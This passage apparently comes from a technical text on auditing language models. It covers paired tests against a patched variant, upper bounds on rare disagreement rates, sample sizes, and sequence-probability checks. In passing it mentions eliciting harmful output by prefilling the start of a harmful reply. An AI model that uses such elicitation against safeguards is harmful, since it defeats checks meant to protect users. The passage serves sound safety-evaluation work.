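Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed because the two versions mostly agree, and the test only has to deal with the prompts on which they differ. When a behaviour is so rare that neither version shows it, every pair agrees and this advantage disappears. The test can then put an upper limit on the rate of disagreement, which depends only on the number of prompts. Eamaz and Soltanalian give this limit for disagreements between a model and a reference version. After n fresh prompts without a disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − η^(1/n), where η is the accepted chance of being wrong. With η at 5%, this is close to 3 ÷ n.

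| Fresh prompts without a disagreement | Disagreement rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million |

This limit serves as d in the transfer bound, and it is far easier to obtain than an overlap of 0.999995 at every token. If two versions never disagreed about whether a response was harmful on 3,000 prompts, the rate of harmful responses to such prompts has probably changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. That is a strong result for a common behaviour, but it still allows 1,000 extra harmful responses a day in a service that answers a million requests daily.

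A margin in percentage points is also misleading for rare behaviour. Suppose the audited model does something dangerous once in a million responses, and a patched version does it once in a thousand. The difference is less than 0.1 points, so the patched version would pass a test with a 2-point margin, although the behaviour is a thousand times more common. With that margin and a churn of 0.1%, Singh's formula gives a sample of only 16 questions, and the two versions would almost certainly agree on all of them. The auditor should instead set the highest acceptable rate, such as one in 100,000, and collect enough responses to rule out a higher one.

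An auditor can reduce the number of responses needed by using prompts that make the behaviour more likely, as Kaya did by writing the start of a harmful reply for the model. If the behaviour's rate under such prompts changes from 10% to 20%, a few hundred responses are enough to detect the change, but they don't show the rate under ordinary prompts.

An auditor with both sets of weights can also calculate how likely each model is to write a particular harmful sentence. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so running each model once over the sentence gives the exact chance that the model would write it under sampling. The auditor could find, for example, that the chance is one in ten million for the audited model and one in a hundred thousand for the variant, without waiting for either model to write the sentence. The method covers only the sentences that the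 auditor thinks of, and a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways.
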